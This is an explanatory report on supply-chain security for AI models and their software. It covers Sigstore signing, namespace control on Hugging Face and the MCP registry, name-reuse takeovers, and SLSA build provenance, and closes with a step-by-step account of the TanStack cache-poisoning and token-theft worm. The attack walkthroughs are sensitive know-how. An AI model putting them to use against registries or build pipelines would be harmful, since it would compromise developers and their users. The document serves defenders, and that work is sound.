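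A certificate's expiry doesn't undo a theft either. If an intruder signs a bad model as Alice on Tuesday, the log will always show that the certificate was valid at the time, and the signature will still pass verification years later unless consumers block it. But the timestamps make the damage easier to contain. Once the laboratory knows when the intruder had access, consumers can reject signatures from those days and keep the rest. Without trusted timestamps, someone who steals a bare key can backdate signatures, which puts every signature by that key in doubt.

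Keyless signing makes the consumer depend on more parties. According to *Threat Model*, an intruder at Fulcio could issue valid certificates for any identity, and one at a login provider could sign as any of its users. An intruder at Rekor could alter timestamps to make an expired certificate look valid. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, five keyholders from different companies and universities share control of the system's root, and changing the top-level keys takes signatures from three of them. A laboratory that gives a partner a bare key avoids all these dependencies.

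Privacy is also worse for individuals. Cosign warns signers that the signature may include personal information, such as their email address, which nobody can delete from the log later. A volunteer who converts models under a pseudonym has good reason to hesitate. Signing through a workflow publishes a repository name instead of an email address, but that name may identify the owner just as well.

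### Who has to watch the log

Sigstore's logs record misuse but don't prevent it. They are modelled on Certificate Transparency, which the web adopted after the 2011 break-in at the certificate authority DigiNotar so that site owners could find certificates issued in their name without permission. The logs help only if somebody checks them, and Fulcio does not monitor them.

Independent monitors can check that the log keeps its old entries and shows everyone the same contents. But only the laboratory knows whether Alice meant to sign a given model, so it has to watch the log for entries that use its own identities.

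Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (December 2025) described work to make Sigstore's monitoring program, rekor-monitor, ready for production. Anyone with a GitHub repository can now run it there and be notified when a given identity appears in a new log entry. A hosted service that sends alerts to subscribers was still a next step, so a small producer had to set up its own monitor.

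Alerts go to the laboratory, so even if one is prompt, anyone who has already downloaded the bad model has to hear about it some other way. Monitoring the laboratory's identity also won't detect an impostor who signs a copy of Heron-8B under a different name, because the laboratory's identity doesn't appear in the signature.

### Sigstore on a model hub

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that model publishers sign with Sigstore and that hubs make this the default for uploads. The hub would act as the login provider. Publishers already log in to upload, so signing would take no extra effort.

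They name computing overhead as one of the more reasonable objections to such a scheme, but their measurements largely answer it. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, hashing and signing Llama 3.1 405B, a repository of about 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, of which signing, including the call to Rekor, took 0.6 seconds. Checking a signature added about 6 milliseconds to the hashing and needed no network connection.

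The proposal aims to stop two attacks from the map of Heron-8B's route: uploads by an unauthorised party (F) and tampering by the hub (G). Using the hub as the login provider weakens the protection against both. Someone who steals the laboratory's hub login can also sign as the laboratory, and an intruder who controls the hub's login system can obtain a certificate in any publisher's name. The only remaining protection is then a log entry, which the laboratory may not notice. Signing through a separate provider before uploading adds a step but keeps the laboratory's signing identity separate from its hub login.

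Meiklejohn and colleagues also expect the log to assure consumers that they are getting the same version of a model as everyone else. A log entry alone can't guarantee this, because Rekor will accept two different manifests that are both labelled Heron-8B version 2. But the entry does ensure that an attacker who sends a special version to one victim leaves public evidence.

### How many people sign

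The best figures on signing habits come from code. Developers using the version-control program Git record changes as commits. The author's name on a commit is whatever the author typed, but a signature can back it up. *Claimed or Attested?* (Mockus, 2026) searched 5.87 billion commits, a large share of the world's public code, and found signatures on 17.59%. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025) examined 60 popular repositories and found valid signatures on 9.65% of the 399,520 commits that actual users had pushed.

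Most of the gap comes from signatures that GitHub makes itself. When someone edits or merges code on its website, GitHub signs the commit with its own key. Mockus counts these signatures, whereas Sharma and Kancherla leave out commits made through the website or by bots. Before that exclusion, their figure was 33.27%. In the repository of the database Redis, the exclusion reduced the number of commits with valid signatures from 2,784 to one. The samples also differ, since one covers public code in general and the other only well-known projects. Mockus also counted signatures without checking whether they were valid.

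The figures are worse when counted by person. Half of the 62.6 million authors in Mockus's data have signatures only from a platform, and 0.74% have a key of their own. In the popular repositories, 8.55% of committers had at least one valid signature.

Many personal keys are also hard to connect to a person. Mockus looked up 398 of them on a public key server and found 78, of which 39 had an email address that matched the author's. Some of the missing keys may be on GitHub or another server. More than one person may also use the same key. Among 32,192 cases where one key had signed for two apparently different authors, Mockus found a shared name or address in 28% and concluded that the rest were pairs of people sharing a key. Some of those pairs could equally be one person using a pseudonym, in which case the key reveals the link between the two identities.

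If signing depends on individual effort, few model authors are likely to do it. Of the four fields Sharma and Kancherla compared, machine-learning projects had the lowest signing rate, at 2.55%, while security projects had 28.35%. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their commits with personal keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that found fewer than 2% of models on the hub used this feature. Sharma and Kancherla suspect the causes are awkward setup, keys scattered across several computers and lack of awareness, though they didn't survey developers.

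Commit signing is an imperfect guide to model signing, because a developer may commit code several times a day while a laboratory may release a model twice a year through an automated pipeline. NVIDIA's signing of its whole catalogue shows that an organisation can reach full coverage once signing is part of publication. GitHub's automatic signatures support the same conclusion, but if a model hub signed uploads this way, it would be vouching only that a logged-in account made the upload.

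Even where producers sign, signature checking lags behind. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto their servers, notes that enforcing signatures during download is still manual.

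## Proof of control over a name on a hub, registry or domain

Few consumers check signatures, so most rely on the name. A developer who wants Heron-8B writes `heron-lab/heron-8b` into a program, and the program downloads whatever the hub currently stores there. The part before the slash is the namespace, which identifies the owner. The developer gets the right files only if the laboratory still holds the `heron-lab` account at the time of the download.

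### What it means to control a name

A party controls a name at a given time if the service that manages the name would let that party publish under it at that time. Control can pass to someone else while the name stays the same, so evidence that the laboratory controlled `heron-lab` in March does not show that it still controlled the name in June.

Control of a name doesn't establish the holder's legal identity. GitHub considers requests to release a username that another person holds only if they are trademark complaints. Until such a complaint succeeds, an account called `heron-lab` could belong to the laboratory, a fan or an impostor. Control doesn't establish authorship either, since the volunteer who quantized Heron-8B controls their own account but didn't train the model.

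A "verified" badge often shows only that the account holder also controls another name, such as a domain. According to *Verifying or approving a domain for your organization*, GitHub displays its badge once an organisation has proved that it controls a domain. GitHub describes this as confirming the organisation's identity, but it does so only for readers who already know whose domain it is. A missing badge is weak evidence of an impostor. In the forum thread *Organization domain name denied even though I am from that organization*, an employee of a large research company reported that Hugging Face had given a badge to one of the company's two accounts and refused it to the other.

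### How the official MCP registry checks publishers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, such as those for reading email or querying a database. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard. Developers find these servers in registries, some of which accept entries from anyone. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes how an attacker could register a server called "github-mcp-server" in such a registry and use it to steal access tokens for code repositories.

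The official registry makes publishers log in, and the login method determines which names they may use. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes four kinds of proof. In the table, the laboratory owns the domain `heron.example`.

| Proof | What the registry checks | Names it allows | Who else could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub login | Which GitHub account approved the login | `io.github.alice/...` | Someone who takes over Alice's account |
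| Workflow token | Which account owns the repository named in an OIDC token from GitHub's build service | `io.github.heron-lab/...` | Someone who can run a workflow in one of that account's repositories |
| DNS record | Whether a signature fits a public key in the domain's DNS records | `example.heron/...` | Someone who can edit those records |
| File on the domain | Whether a signature fits a public key in a file on the domain's website | `example.heron/...` | Someone who can put files on the web server |

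The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's directory of domains, and a TXT record is a line of text that a domain's holder can add to it. The laboratory would use one like this:

1. It generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. It adds the TXT record `v=MCPv1; k=ed25519; p=...`, in which k names the signature algorithm and p is the public key.
3. Its publishing tool signs a timestamp with the private key and sends the signature to the registry.
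4. The registry looks up the record and checks the signature against the public key.
5. If the signature fits, the registry lets the laboratory publish under the domain name written backwards.

The person logging in signs a timestamp, which shows that they have the private key for a public key that someone with control of the domain put there. The signature doesn't cover the server's code, so it doesn't show what they are about to publish.

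For the file method, the laboratory puts the same record on its website at `/.well-known/mcp-registry-auth`. The registry fetches it over an encrypted connection and doesn't follow redirects, so the key has to come from the domain itself, not a site it redirects to.

The documentation is inconsistent about old keys. According to one passage, the registry will try an old record first and reject the login. According to another, the registry tries every valid key, so an old record doesn't block a login with the right one. If the second passage is correct, old records are a security risk, because a former employee who kept a retired private key could still log in. The laboratory should delete the old record whenever it changes keys.

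The registry now allows only the owners of a GitHub organisation to publish under the organisation's names, because otherwise any member could publish a server in its name or overwrite an existing one. The ordinary interactive login can't currently read a person's role in an organisation, so owners have to use a workflow or a personal access token.

The workflow method may leave a way around this rule. According to OSV's *GHSA-95c3-6vvw-4mrq* (2026), a security advisory on the registry's software, the registry grants the right to publish based on the repository owner named in the token. That field identifies the organisation but not the role of whoever started the job. A member who can add a workflow to any of the organisation's repositories could probably publish under its name without being an owner.

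The advisory concerns a different flaw. An OIDC token names an audience, the service it is meant for, but every copy of the registry software used the same audience, `mcp-registry`. If the laboratory logged in to a registry run by an attacker, the attacker could use the laboratory's token to publish as the laboratory on the official registry until the token expired. The developers fixed this in version 1.7.6. NVD's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail* describes another flaw, fixed in version 1.7.9, that let publishers attach their own names to software packages they didn't control. The registry had checked the name properly but not its connection to the software.

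The official registry is still in preview, and its documentation warns of breaking changes and possible data loss before the full release. A consumer who builds on it now should keep their own record of the servers they have approved.

### Reused names on Hugging Face

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account's name. The new holder can then create a model under the old model's name, and programs that refer to the model by name will download the new files.

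After a deletion, programs that request the model get a 404 ("not found") response and stop working, so somebody may investigate before an attacker takes the name. Transferring a model to another account gives less warning, because Hugging Face answers requests for the old name with a 307 response, which redirects them to the new one.

Suppose a company called Osprey buys the laboratory:

1. The laboratory transfers Heron-8B to Osprey's account, and Hugging Face redirects `heron-lab/heron-8b` to `osprey/heron-8b`.
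2. Osprey's staff delete the empty `heron-lab` account.
3. An attacker registers `heron-lab` and uploads a malicious model called `heron-8b`.
4. The redirect stops working, and programs that use the old name download the attacker's model.

Users see no interruption, so SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* describes this version as less likely to arouse suspicion. The attacker hasn't broken into anything and does control `heron-lab`, so they would pass any test of namespace control.

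Osprey could have prevented the attack by keeping the old account. Hugging Face stated in the forum thread *Claiming inactive username* that it doesn't remove inactive accounts or transfer their names. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, only an administrator of the old organisation can transfer a model out of it, so whoever transfers a model is also well placed to keep the account.

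Unit 42 tested the attack on two cloud platforms. Customers of Google's Vertex AI can run Hugging Face models from a catalogue, where a green check mark shows that Google has verified a model as deployable. The researchers found models with the check mark whose authors' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, a program that connects to an attacker's computer and accepts commands from it. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they could run commands inside its container, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the platform.

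The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers obtained the permissions of the machine serving the model, which gave them initial access to the customer's environment. They removed the malicious code from both models after the tests. Google's check mark did not protect users because Google had verified a model under that name, but the platform then fetched whatever model was currently under that name.

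Unit 42 also searched GitHub for programs that load Hugging Face models by name and checked whether the model authors' names were free to register. It found thousands of exposed repositories, some well known. In some, the model name was a default setting, so people could run the program without choosing the model. Unit 42 doesn't give an exact count or estimate how many of these programs are in regular use, so the number of people at risk is unknown. The tests show that the attack works, but they aren't evidence that criminals have used it.

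Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans its catalogue daily and blocks deployment of models whose authors have disappeared. This leaves a gap of up to a day. If an attacker registers the missing author's name between two scans, the author exists again, so a scan that looks only for missing authors would find nothing wrong. To catch this, the scan would have to check whether the account is still the same one.

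It is unclear what Hugging Face has changed since Unit 42 published its study. Unit 42 informed the company but described the risk as still present at publication. *How to change your username*, a forum review of how the site handles renamed organisations, found staff posts from 2021 and 2023 that don't settle the current policy on redirects. Consumers should assume that someone else can register a deleted name.

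### Expired domains and renamed accounts

If the laboratory stops paying for `heron.example`, someone else can register it, add a TXT record with their own key, pass every step of the MCP registry's login check and publish under `example.heron`. An attacker who doesn't want to wait for the registration to lapse can instead take over the laboratory's account at its registrar, the company that manages the registration. It is hard to say how often such takeovers happen. *Domijn* (2026), a study of registrars for the Dutch domain .nl, noted a lack of scientific work on their likelihood.

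GitHub accounts cause similar problems for MCP servers, because many registries store only links to code on GitHub. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examined 52,539 listings in four unofficial registries in mid-2025. It found 212 links to accounts that no longer existed and 304 working links that relied on a redirect from an account's old name, which anyone could register. Together they make up about 1% of the listings. The count of 212 may be slightly too high, because GitHub releases a deleted name only after 90 days and the test couldn't determine whether that time had passed.

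In 139 cases, a developer who had changed names resubmitted the server under the new account. The old entry remained, so users could pick either entry, but only the new one was safe from a takeover.

GitHub is stricter about calls to an action, a reusable step in an automated workflow. According to GitHub's *Renaming a repository*, it doesn't redirect these calls after the action's repository is renamed, so the workflow stops with an error. This is inconvenient, but it makes the developer look up the new name while the old one is still harmless.

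Sometimes an attacker can take over a deleted app's web address without the old owner's account name. Hugging Face hosts small web apps, and each app's address joins the owner's name and the app's name with a hyphen. An app called `demo` owned by `heron-lab` would therefore have the same address as an app called `lab-demo` owned by `heron`. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) recorded 5,069 app deletions in 30 days and found nine outside websites that still embedded a deleted app whose address an attacker could claim this way. The count is a lower bound, according to the study. A rule against reissuing account names wouldn't prevent these takeovers, because the attacker uses a different account name.

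### The fake OpenAI repository

In May 2026 a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. It imitated OpenAI's model `openai/privacy-filter`, copying the description almost word for word, but added instructions to run a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The script fetched the malicious command with a function named `_verify_checksum_integrity()`, which a developer skimming the code might have taken for a safety check.

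News reports put the number of downloads at over 240,000, a figure from HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered the repository, counted about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours and considered both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The first version of its report, published on 7 May, already included a similar warning about its figure of over 200,000 downloads. But heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* repeated the download figure without the warning and mentioned automated accounts only in connection with the likes.

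The evidence of inflation is stronger for the likes than for the downloads. Of the 667 accounts, 657 had names that fit one of two machine-like patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by digits. HiddenLayer offers no comparable evidence about the downloads, though an attacker who fakes likes has good reason to fake downloads too. The malware ran only if someone started the script on Windows, so the number of victims could be far below 244,000. Nobody has published a reliable estimate.

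Proof of namespace control would not have exposed the fake, because the attackers had registered `Open-OSS` and could have proved that they controlled it. Namespaces do make such fakes easier to detect, because there is less to check. *Child Thread*, a discussion of package names among developers of the programming language Rust, points out that namespaces confine lookalikes to the owner's part of the name. Here `privacy-filter` was identical to the original and only the owner was wrong. A company that allowed downloads only from a list of approved owners would have blocked the fake, but someone would have had to establish that OpenAI's account is `openai`.

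The check is harder where owners don't appear in the name. On npm, anyone can publish a package named after a well-known product with "-mcp" or "-mcp-server" added. *A First Look* found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in such additions. In 80.6% of the groups, the packages came from different developers. Most of these packages may be honest attempts to connect the same product, but their names don't show which, if any, comes from the product's maker.

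### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | If someone else takes over an old name | If the consumer picks a lookalike | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin a commit | The new holder's files don't match | No protection | Someone has to review each update |
| Never reissue names | The takeover can't happen through re-registration | No protection | Honest users can't have abandoned names |
| Remember the first key seen | The new holder lacks the key | No protection | Every change of key causes an alarm |
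| Bind the name to a signing identity | The new holder can't sign as expected | No protection, because the impostor can bind the fake name to their own identity | Someone has to manage changes of identity |

A model on Hugging Face is a Git repository, and each commit has an identifier computed by hashing its contents and history. A consumer can put this identifier in the instruction that loads the model:

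```
from_pretrained("heron-lab/heron-8b", revision="<commit identifier>")
```

Someone who takes over `heron-lab` can't feasibly produce different files with the same identifier. A download pinned to the original commit returns the original files if they upload that commit, and fails otherwise. The pin must be a commit, because the account holder can move a branch or a version tag to other files. The consumer also relies on the hub to send the commit's files, unless their software recomputes the hashes.

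Few developers pin the models they use to a specific version. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined 401 popular open-source applications as they stood in February 2024 and found that 47 (12%) specified a version of any model. Since this count includes version tags, the share that pinned an exact commit may be lower. In 59% of the applications, the models' names appeared only in the source code, so a company that wants to find and pin its models can't rely on configuration files or documentation.

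A program that pins a model still stops working if the laboratory deletes its account. Unit 42 therefore recommends that companies scan important models and store their own copies. A company that does this no longer depends on the name, but it needs enough storage. One copy of the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, at two bytes per weight, takes up about 810 gigabytes.

A hub that never reissued names would protect even consumers who take no precautions. But people have legitimate reasons to want a name back. The Hugging Face user MaxwellMeyer had renamed a personal account to `PramaLLC` and later needed that name for the company's organisation account, so staff renamed the personal account to free the name. Under a strict rule, the company would have lost its own name, and a rule with exceptions would require staff to tell honest applicants from impostors. GitHub, by contrast, forbids people to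 hold names inactively for future use, so an owner who keeps an old account there only as a precaution may be breaking the rules.

A waiting period before an old username can be reused is a compromise. Forgejo, a program for running code-hosting sites, can block reuse for a chosen number of days, though this setting is off by default. The delay helps when deleting a name causes errors, because consumers have time to notice and change their programs. It helps much less when a redirect keeps everything working, because nobody notices that a change is needed until the delay is over.

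Remembering the first key is a form of trust on first use. It needs no central authority, but it works only for signed artifacts and only if the consumer keeps the key between downloads. Companies often run programs on temporary machines that start with no stored keys, so they would have to keep the keys in a shared file and decide who may change it. When the laboratory replaces its key, consumers get the same warning as in an attack, and those who learn to dismiss it lose the protection.

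The registry can also keep the record of which signing identity belongs to each name. *MCP-38* recommends that registries store a key or certificate for each server. For Heron-8B, the hub would record that only a certain key or workflow may sign files under `heron-lab/heron-8b`, and consumers' software would enforce this from the first download. It is hard to decide who may change the record. Letting the account holder change it at will gives the same power to anyone who takes over the account, but if nobody can change it, a laboratory that loses its key also loses the name. A sensible rule would require the old identity to approve the new one, with a slow and public recovery procedure for lost keys.

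The signing identity may be a name that someone else can take over. If the record specifies a workflow in the GitHub repository `heron-lab/heron` and the laboratory deletes its GitHub account, a stranger who later registers `heron-lab` can recreate the repository and obtain certificates with the same identity. GitHub also gives every account a permanent number that doesn't pass to the next holder of the name, and it includes this number in workflow tokens. A registry that stored the number with the name could tell the two owners apart.

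## Build provenance for software and how malware came to carry it

An account's permanent number can show that `heron-lab` still has the same owner, but evidence of how the laboratory made the files it publishes there has to come from build provenance. Build provenance is most developed for ordinary software, which AI systems depend on heavily. For example, a malicious version of any library in Heron-8B's training code could steal the laboratory's passwords or alter the weights.

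A build turns source code into the package people install. Many open-source projects run their builds on an automated service such as GitHub Actions, which starts a temporary machine, called a runner, to carry out the steps in a workflow file. Build provenance connects the package that users install to the source code that reviewers read.

The usual format for build provenance records comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification that also defines levels for how far a consumer can rely on them.

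### The fields of a provenance statement

Suppose the laboratory also publishes `heron-client`, a JavaScript library that lets web programs call Heron-8B. The provenance for one release might look like this, with invented values:

```
{
  "_type": "(in-toto statement, version 1)",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "heron-client-2.1.0.tgz",
      "digest": { "sha512": "a90c..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "(SLSA provenance, version 1)",
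  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "(GitHub Actions workflow)",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "heron-lab/heron-client",
        "workflow": ".github/workflows/release.yml",
        "ref": "refs/heads/main"
      },
      "internalParameters": { "repository_owner_id": "81230" },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "source code",
          "digest": { "gitCommit": "3fd8..." } }
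      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "(GitHub-hosted runner)" },
      "metadata": { "invocationId": "run 5120, attempt 1" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outer layer is the in-toto statement that OMS also uses. The predicate follows SLSA's schema, which separates the definition of the build from the details of the run.

| Field | What it records | How a consumer can use it |
|---|---|---|
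| `subject` | The package and its digest | Confirm that the record is about the downloaded file |
| `buildType` | The kind of build | Know how to interpret the parameters |
| `externalParameters` | Choices open to whoever started the build, such as repository and branch | Compare them with the expected values |
| `internalParameters` | Values that the build service set | Investigate an incident, or recognise an account by its permanent number |
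| `resolvedDependencies` | Files that the build used, with digests | Search for an input with a known flaw |
| `builder` | The system that ran the build | Decide whether to believe the other fields |
| `metadata` | The particular run | Find its log |

According to *package v1*, the documentation of a programming library for build provenance records, the builder's identity implies how accurate and complete the build definition is. A consumer who doesn't recognise the builder has no reason to believe the rest of the record.

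The list of dependencies is the least reliable field. If a build script downloads a second script, which then downloads an archive, the record should list both files, but the SLSA specification requires only best effort, even at its highest current level. An empty list doesn't mean the build had no dependencies, because an empty field is equivalent to a missing one in SLSA.

The record has no field for its SLSA level. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* notes that even the version number in the predicate type stayed the same when the specification moved to version 1.2. Someone has to assess the builder separately to decide which level to assign to its signatures. This made it easy for people to attach the wrong level to the TanStack malware described below.

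### Build levels and the Source track

SLSA's *Security levels* starts at Build Level 0, which requires nothing. The levels above it differ mainly in whom the consumer has to trust.

| Level | Requirement | Whom the consumer trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Build Level 1 | A record of how the producer built the package, possibly unsigned | The producer, and everyone who could have edited the record |
| Build Level 2 | A hosted build service runs the build and signs the record | The service, and every developer who can influence the build |
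| Build Level 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | The service |

Level 1 catches mistakes, such as a release from the wrong branch, but anyone can forge the provenance record. In an early summary, SLSA rated protection against tampering as weak at Level 2 and strong at Level 3. On GitHub, a project reaches Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing its own, so the consumer also has to trust whoever controls that workflow.

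A level applies to one package, not to its dependencies. `heron-client` could reach Level 3 and still include a library that somebody built on a laptop with no record of the build.

Build levels also take the source code as given. SLSA cites a contractor at the cryptocurrency project SushiSwap who had access to the repository and added code that redirected money to himself. A perfect build of that code would have produced perfect provenance. Version 1.2 of the specification therefore added a Source track, which grades how a project handles changes to its code:

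- Source Level 1 requires a version-control system.
- Source Level 2 requires a lasting history and a provenance record for each revision.
- Source Level 3 requires the project to enforce its technical rules continuously, for example that every change passes certain tests.
- Source Level 4 requires two trusted people to review each change.

Here the consumer trusts the service that hosts the code to enforce the rules and record them honestly. At Level 4, the consumer also trusts that the two reviewers are different people and that they read what they approve.

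The two tracks work best together. If users of XZ Utils had accepted only archives that a hosted service built from the public source, Jia Tan would have had to put the whole backdoor in the repository, where other people could have found it. SLSA does not guarantee any further protection against malicious producers.

### Trusted publishing

Projects used to store a registry password or a long-lived access token in their build service, and anyone who stole it could publish from anywhere. Trusted publishing replaces the stored secret with an OIDC token, as Datadog Security Labs explains in its advice to npm maintainers. For `heron-client`, it works like this:

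1. A maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, it asks GitHub for an OIDC token, which names the repository, the workflow and the branch.
3. npm checks the token and compares it with the maintainer's settings.
4. If they match, npm issues a credential that lasts only long enough to publish.

The workflow can use the same identity to get a Fulcio certificate and sign the provenance. GitHub, which owns npm, considers removing long-lived credentials the most useful thing a project can do against supply-chain attacks.

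However, the settings can be too loose. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes research by Bloom Security, which found that npm had compared the repository's name instead of its permanent number, leaving more than 1,500 packages open to takeover. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it. Most of the packages were small, and together they had about 10 million downloads, fewer than one popular package, TanStack's React Router, gets in a week.

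A package can also have several publishing configurations, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Maintainers therefore don't need to keep an old-style token for test releases, but matching any one configuration is enough to publish, so each extra configuration gives an attacker another way to publish.

There is a deeper limitation. npm can tell which workflow a token belongs to, but not which program inside the workflow is using it.

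### How malware reached TanStack's release job

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two per package. The attacker had not stolen an npm password or changed the release workflow. TanStack's *Postmortem* describes how the attack crossed three trust boundaries.

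Anyone can copy a public repository, edit the copy (a fork) and propose the edit as a pull request. TanStack had a workflow that measured how much each pull request would enlarge its packages. Its trigger, `pull_request_target`, runs workflows in the context of the main repository and skips the approval that GitHub normally requires for a first-time contributor. The workflow built the code in the attacker's pull request, which planted files in the project's cache of downloaded packages. Whoever wrote the workflow had seen the danger and tried to give the job read-only permission, but that setting doesn't apply to the cache.

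The release workflow used the same cache. The attacker worked out which label the workflow would use to look up its packages and saved the planted files under that label. Two minutes later, the attacker removed all edits from the pull request and closed it. Nearly eight hours after that, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow, and it loaded the planted files.

The release job had permission to request an OIDC token because it needed one to publish. The planted code found the token in the runner's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran because the tests had failed.

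TanStack concludes that the attack needed all three weaknesses. Researchers had warned about each for years, and the attacker reused a published script for reading the runner's memory, including the comment crediting its source.

The malicious packages also listed a dependency that appeared to come from `tanstack/router`, TanStack's own repository. OSV's *Malware in @tanstack/\* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026) explains that GitHub serves commits from every fork under the original repository's name, so the attacker could upload the code to a fork and refer to it as TanStack's. The dependency then made its own installation fail, so npm discarded it and left no trace of it in the folder of installed packages.

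### The spread to Mistral AI and other companies

The malware, a worm that researchers call Mini Shai-Hulud, ran as soon as someone installed an affected package. It collected passwords and keys for cloud services, GitHub and npm, then looked up which other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them.

The worm reached more than 170 packages. In *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, NewMaxx (2026) counted at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions the next day, and warned that the totals were still changing. Of those packages, 65 came from the automation company UiPath. The worm also infected packages from the French AI company Mistral AI on both npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, it reached version 0.10.1 of `guardrails-ai` too, a library that developers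 use to check the inputs and outputs of language models.

Mistral's infected packages were client libraries, which programs use to call the company's models. A signature on a Mistral model's weights would not have helped a developer who installed one of these libraries, because the attack targeted the libraries rather than the weights.

An outside researcher reported the attack about half an hour after the first malicious versions appeared. But Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) dates the first malicious code on its build machines to 19:21, about a minute after those versions appeared. Grafana, which makes monitoring software, replaced the credentials it thought the worm had taken but missed one, which an attacker used to copy all the company's repositories. The attacker then demanded a ransom, and Grafana refused to pay. Its investigators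 found no sign that the attacker had reached customers' production systems.

npm also made the cleanup slower. It doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to wait for npm's staff to remove most of the malicious versions, and people could still install them in the meantime.

### Why Level 3 was the wrong label

All 84 malicious TanStack versions carried valid provenance. The security company StepSecurity described the provenance as SLSA Build Level 3, and the description spread after Infosecurity Magazine repeated it. In a published correction, SLSA said that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build Level 2.

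The difference matters because Level 3 has three requirements that bear on this attack: a build must not be able to plant files in a cache that another build uses, access the service's secrets (such as the key that signs provenance), or influence the environment of a later build. TanStack's setup failed all three, so SLSA is right that a Level 3 service would have blocked this route at the cache.

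Level 3 would not have blocked every route to the same result. It isolates builds from each other, but a build still runs its own dependencies. If the attacker had put the malware in a library that TanStack's release job normally downloads, the attack would not have involved a cache, and a Level 3 service would have recorded the build accurately. SLSA acknowledges that an attacker who controls the code inside a trusted builder can still produce provenance that meets the rules.

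SLSA also describes trust at Level 2 as trust in each individual developer. But the TanStack attacker was a stranger with a fork, which suggests that users were in effect trusting anyone whose code could reach the pipeline.

### What valid provenance is worth

Critics argue that if malware can carry valid provenance, then provenance doesn't help anyone avoid malware, and a badge that displays it may do harm by reassuring people. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* says of a similar set of attacks that provenance shows where a build ran but "nothing about whether anyone authorised that build". HeroDevs, a company that maintains old software for a fee, adds that the method would work on any project with the same weaknesses, and that AI tools have them too. Malware with valid provenance kept appearing, as in the npm compromises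 that Socket and Mascellino reported in August and September.

SLSA's answer is that provenance records what happened, and the consumer needs a policy to decide whether it was good enough. SLSA also lists attacks that provenance does stop. An impostor who registers a package with a similar name can't produce provenance from the real project's repository, and neither can a thief who uses a stolen password to upload a package from a laptop. In the attack on the testing company Codecov, the attacker used leaked credentials to replace a file that users downloaded directly. Provenance would have shown that the replacement didn't come from Codecov's normal build.

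Critics are right that npm's check mark is not a reason to install a package, but provenance is not worthless. If consumers reject packages without the expected provenance, a stolen password is no longer enough, and an attacker has to compromise the build. TanStack's attacker did this by exploiting three linked weaknesses, with some luck, which is harder than tricking one maintainer out of a password. As with signatures, the benefit disappears if consumers also accept packages without provenance.

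SLSA calls the TanStack attestations accurate because they named the real builder, repository and workflow, but they gave the wrong impression of what went into the packages. They tied the packages to a commit of TanStack's source code, and an uncompromised build of that commit would not have contained the malware, a 2.3-megabyte file called `router_init.js`. The poisoned cache was also an input to the build, but the best-effort rule for dependencies lets a valid record omit it.

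### Which checks would have raised an alarm

Besides looking at the badge, a consumer could have compared the record with a list of expected values. For the malicious TanStack versions, the comparison would have gone as follows.

| Check | What it would have found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | A genuine Sigstore signature | Passes |
| Expected builder | A GitHub-hosted runner | Passes |
| Expected repository | `TanStack/router` | Passes |
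| Expected workflow and branch | `release.yml` on `main` | Passes |
| Source code | An ordinary commit by the project | Probably passes |
| Build Level 3 | A Level 2 builder | Fails, but so would TanStack's honest releases |
| Outcome of the run | Both runs ended in failure | Raises an alarm |
| Independent rebuild from the same source | A package without `router_init.js` | Raises an alarm |

Source attestations would not have helped much, although SLSA recommends them in its reply. They are useful when an attacker changes the project's code, which this attacker did not do.

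The clearest sign of trouble was that both runs failed but still published dozens of packages. A run that fails its tests should not publish anything. The provenance identifies the run, so anyone could have looked up its outcome, but standard tools for checking SLSA provenance don't check it. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. The runs ended six to eight seconds after npm received the packages, so an alert could have come quickly, but it might still have been too late for Grafana.

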